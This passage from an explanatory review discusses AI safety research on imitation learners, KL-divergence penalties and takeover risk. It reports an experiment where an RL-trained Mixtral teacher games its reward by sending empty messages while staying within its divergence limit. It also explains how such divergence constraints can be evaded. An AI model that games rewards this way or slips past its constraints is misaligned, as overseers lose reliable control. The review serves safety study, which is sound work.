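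*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents that must also earn a reward in a world where some mistakes are permanent. Its upper limit on the average loss per step shrinks slowly when describing a situation takes many numbers. With ten numbers, halving the limit takes about four million times as many steps.

### Staying close to an imitator

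Developers often use an imitator to restrain another system. When they train a language model with reinforcement learning, they penalize it for moving too far from the original model, which only predicts text. They hope that a model that stays close to an imitation of people will not do anything very inhuman.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows why penalizing an agent for diverging from a model that imitates humans can fail to keep the agent safe. The penalty limits the agent's divergence from the imitator, but safety depends on its divergence from the human. Suppose a person would never take some action, but the imitator gives it a probability of one in a thousand because it can't rule the action out. An agent that copies the imitator exactly will take the action once in a thousand times, so its divergence is zero from the imitator but infinite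 from the person.

Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable explanation of human behavior and gives shorter programs more weight. It works as follows:

1. Take any program that predicts the human correctly so far. Change it so that it predicts the same behavior until some new event happens, and reward-seeking behavior after that.
2. Both programs fit the past equally well, because the event has never happened. Past data therefore can't reduce the weight of the changed program relative to the original.
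3. If the change adds *k* bits to the program, the changed version keeps at least 2⁻ᵏ times the original's weight.
4. An agent can wait for the event and then seek reward in any way it likes. This costs it at most about 0.69*k* nats of divergence from the imitator, however long it continues.

Simple changes need few bits, so the agent can make them within its limit. More demonstrations help only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened before, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extraordinarily slowly. They point out that developers of self-driving cars still meet unprecedented road conditions all the time, despite enormous datasets. Limiting total variation distance instead would be worse, because even with a perfect copy of the human as the reference, only reward-maximizing actions would become more likely.

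Cohen and colleagues also tested the idea on Mixtral, an open language model trained to predict text. They used it to simulate a conversation between a teacher and a student, then trained the teacher with reinforcement learning. The teacher's reward for each student reply depended on how positive another program rated the reply. The teacher could diverge from Mixtral by at most 10 or 20 nats over a whole conversation. A limit of 20 nats allows an agent to commit to a course of action to which the imitator gives a probability of one in 485 million.

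With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies too, and since each one counts as neutral and earns half the maximum reward, a long empty conversation could accumulate a lot of reward. Most of the divergence came at the beginning, because after a few empty turns the original Mixtral also predicted more of them, so further empty turns added almost no divergence. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher did this less consistently. When another language model compared transcripts, it rated the original Mixtral teacher better than the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time and better than the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time.

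A limit of 10 nats would allow behavior that appears in one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would repeatedly answer a student with silence. If they are right, the trained teacher was further from human behavior than from the model that imitates it.

This experiment supports only part of the theory. Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian imitator, the researchers kept only six training runs, and the result was rude rather than dangerous. Still, a few early departures from human behavior made all the later ones likely, so the departures shared a cause.

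One proposal is to use the imitator that asks for help as the reference instead. As long as this imitator gives enough weight to the correct model of the human, it never assigns an action a higher probability than the human would. An agent kept close to it is therefore at least as close to the human. But nobody knows how to build a practical version, and the agent would sometimes have to stop and wait for a person.

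### Learning after training ends

Byrnes (2026) raises a different objection in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. He argues that pure imitators can't do everything people do, because they can't copy the way people build up new knowledge over years. He imagines a network trained to imitate a game-playing program as it improves from beginner to expert. The imitator's weights are fixed after training, so to go on improving as the program would, it would have to reproduce millions of changes to the program's weights without changing its own. Byrnes thinks no practical network can do this, although an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could.

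One reader replied that a language model can write notes to itself and build on them later. Byrnes answered that notes about a truly new field are of little use to someone who hasn't learned its concepts, and that a model with fixed weights starts afresh each time it reads them. The reader thought that reinforcement learning might teach a model to write useful notes, but that model would no longer be trained by imitation alone. The successes of today's commercial models don't settle the question either, because their developers already add reinforcement learning.

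If Byrnes is right, developers who want a system that keeps learning have to add another learning algorithm. As he points out, the result is no longer imitation learning. Cohen and Hutter's third premise would no longer apply, because what the system learns afterwards would depend on the new algorithm and its objective. The imitator that asks for help keeps learning by imitation alone, but only while a demonstrator supplies examples. It can imitate a person who makes discoveries, but this gives it no way to make its own.

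### People with great power

Other critics question the first premise. Grilo (2024) reproduced parts of Cohen and Hutter's paper in a forum post of the same title and defended the paper in the discussion that followed. Matthew Barnett objected there that no human has taken control of humanity because nobody has been able to, which is little evidence of what people would do if they could. He agreed that imitators are probably safe, but his reason was that he doubts they will be powerful enough to take over, and he considers weakness a poor basis for safety in the long run.

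Grilo replied that people usually gain power gradually, that many imitators would hold one another in check, and that hardly anyone wants human extinction. Barnett was also fairly confident that most people would not want extinction, but he stressed that this is a guess about a situation nobody has experienced.

Geoffrey Miller objected that some extremists do want mass death, so a system that imitated them could be dangerous. Grilo answered that such groups can't afford to train the most powerful models. Even if so, a model trained on text by millions of people also learns from the worst of them. Suppose one person in 100,000 would cause mass harm if given the power. A model that faithfully imitated the whole population would behave like such a person in one run out of 100,000, or ten times a day at a million runs a day. Few such people ever gain the power to act, but every run of a model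 may have the same abilities and access. Developers can make this behavior much rarer by choosing whom the model imitates or by sampling at a low temperature, though both make the model a less faithful copy of the population.

### What developers deploy

Cohen and Hutter suggest that regulators could treat imitation learners more leniently than agents trained to plan over the long term, which they consider a serious extinction risk. But few of the most capable systems would qualify. Cohen and colleagues describe all cutting-edge language models as reinforcement learning agents kept close to a predictive model. A safety argument for these models must also cover the reinforcement learning. The silent teacher example shows that limiting how far a model moves from the imitator may not be enough.
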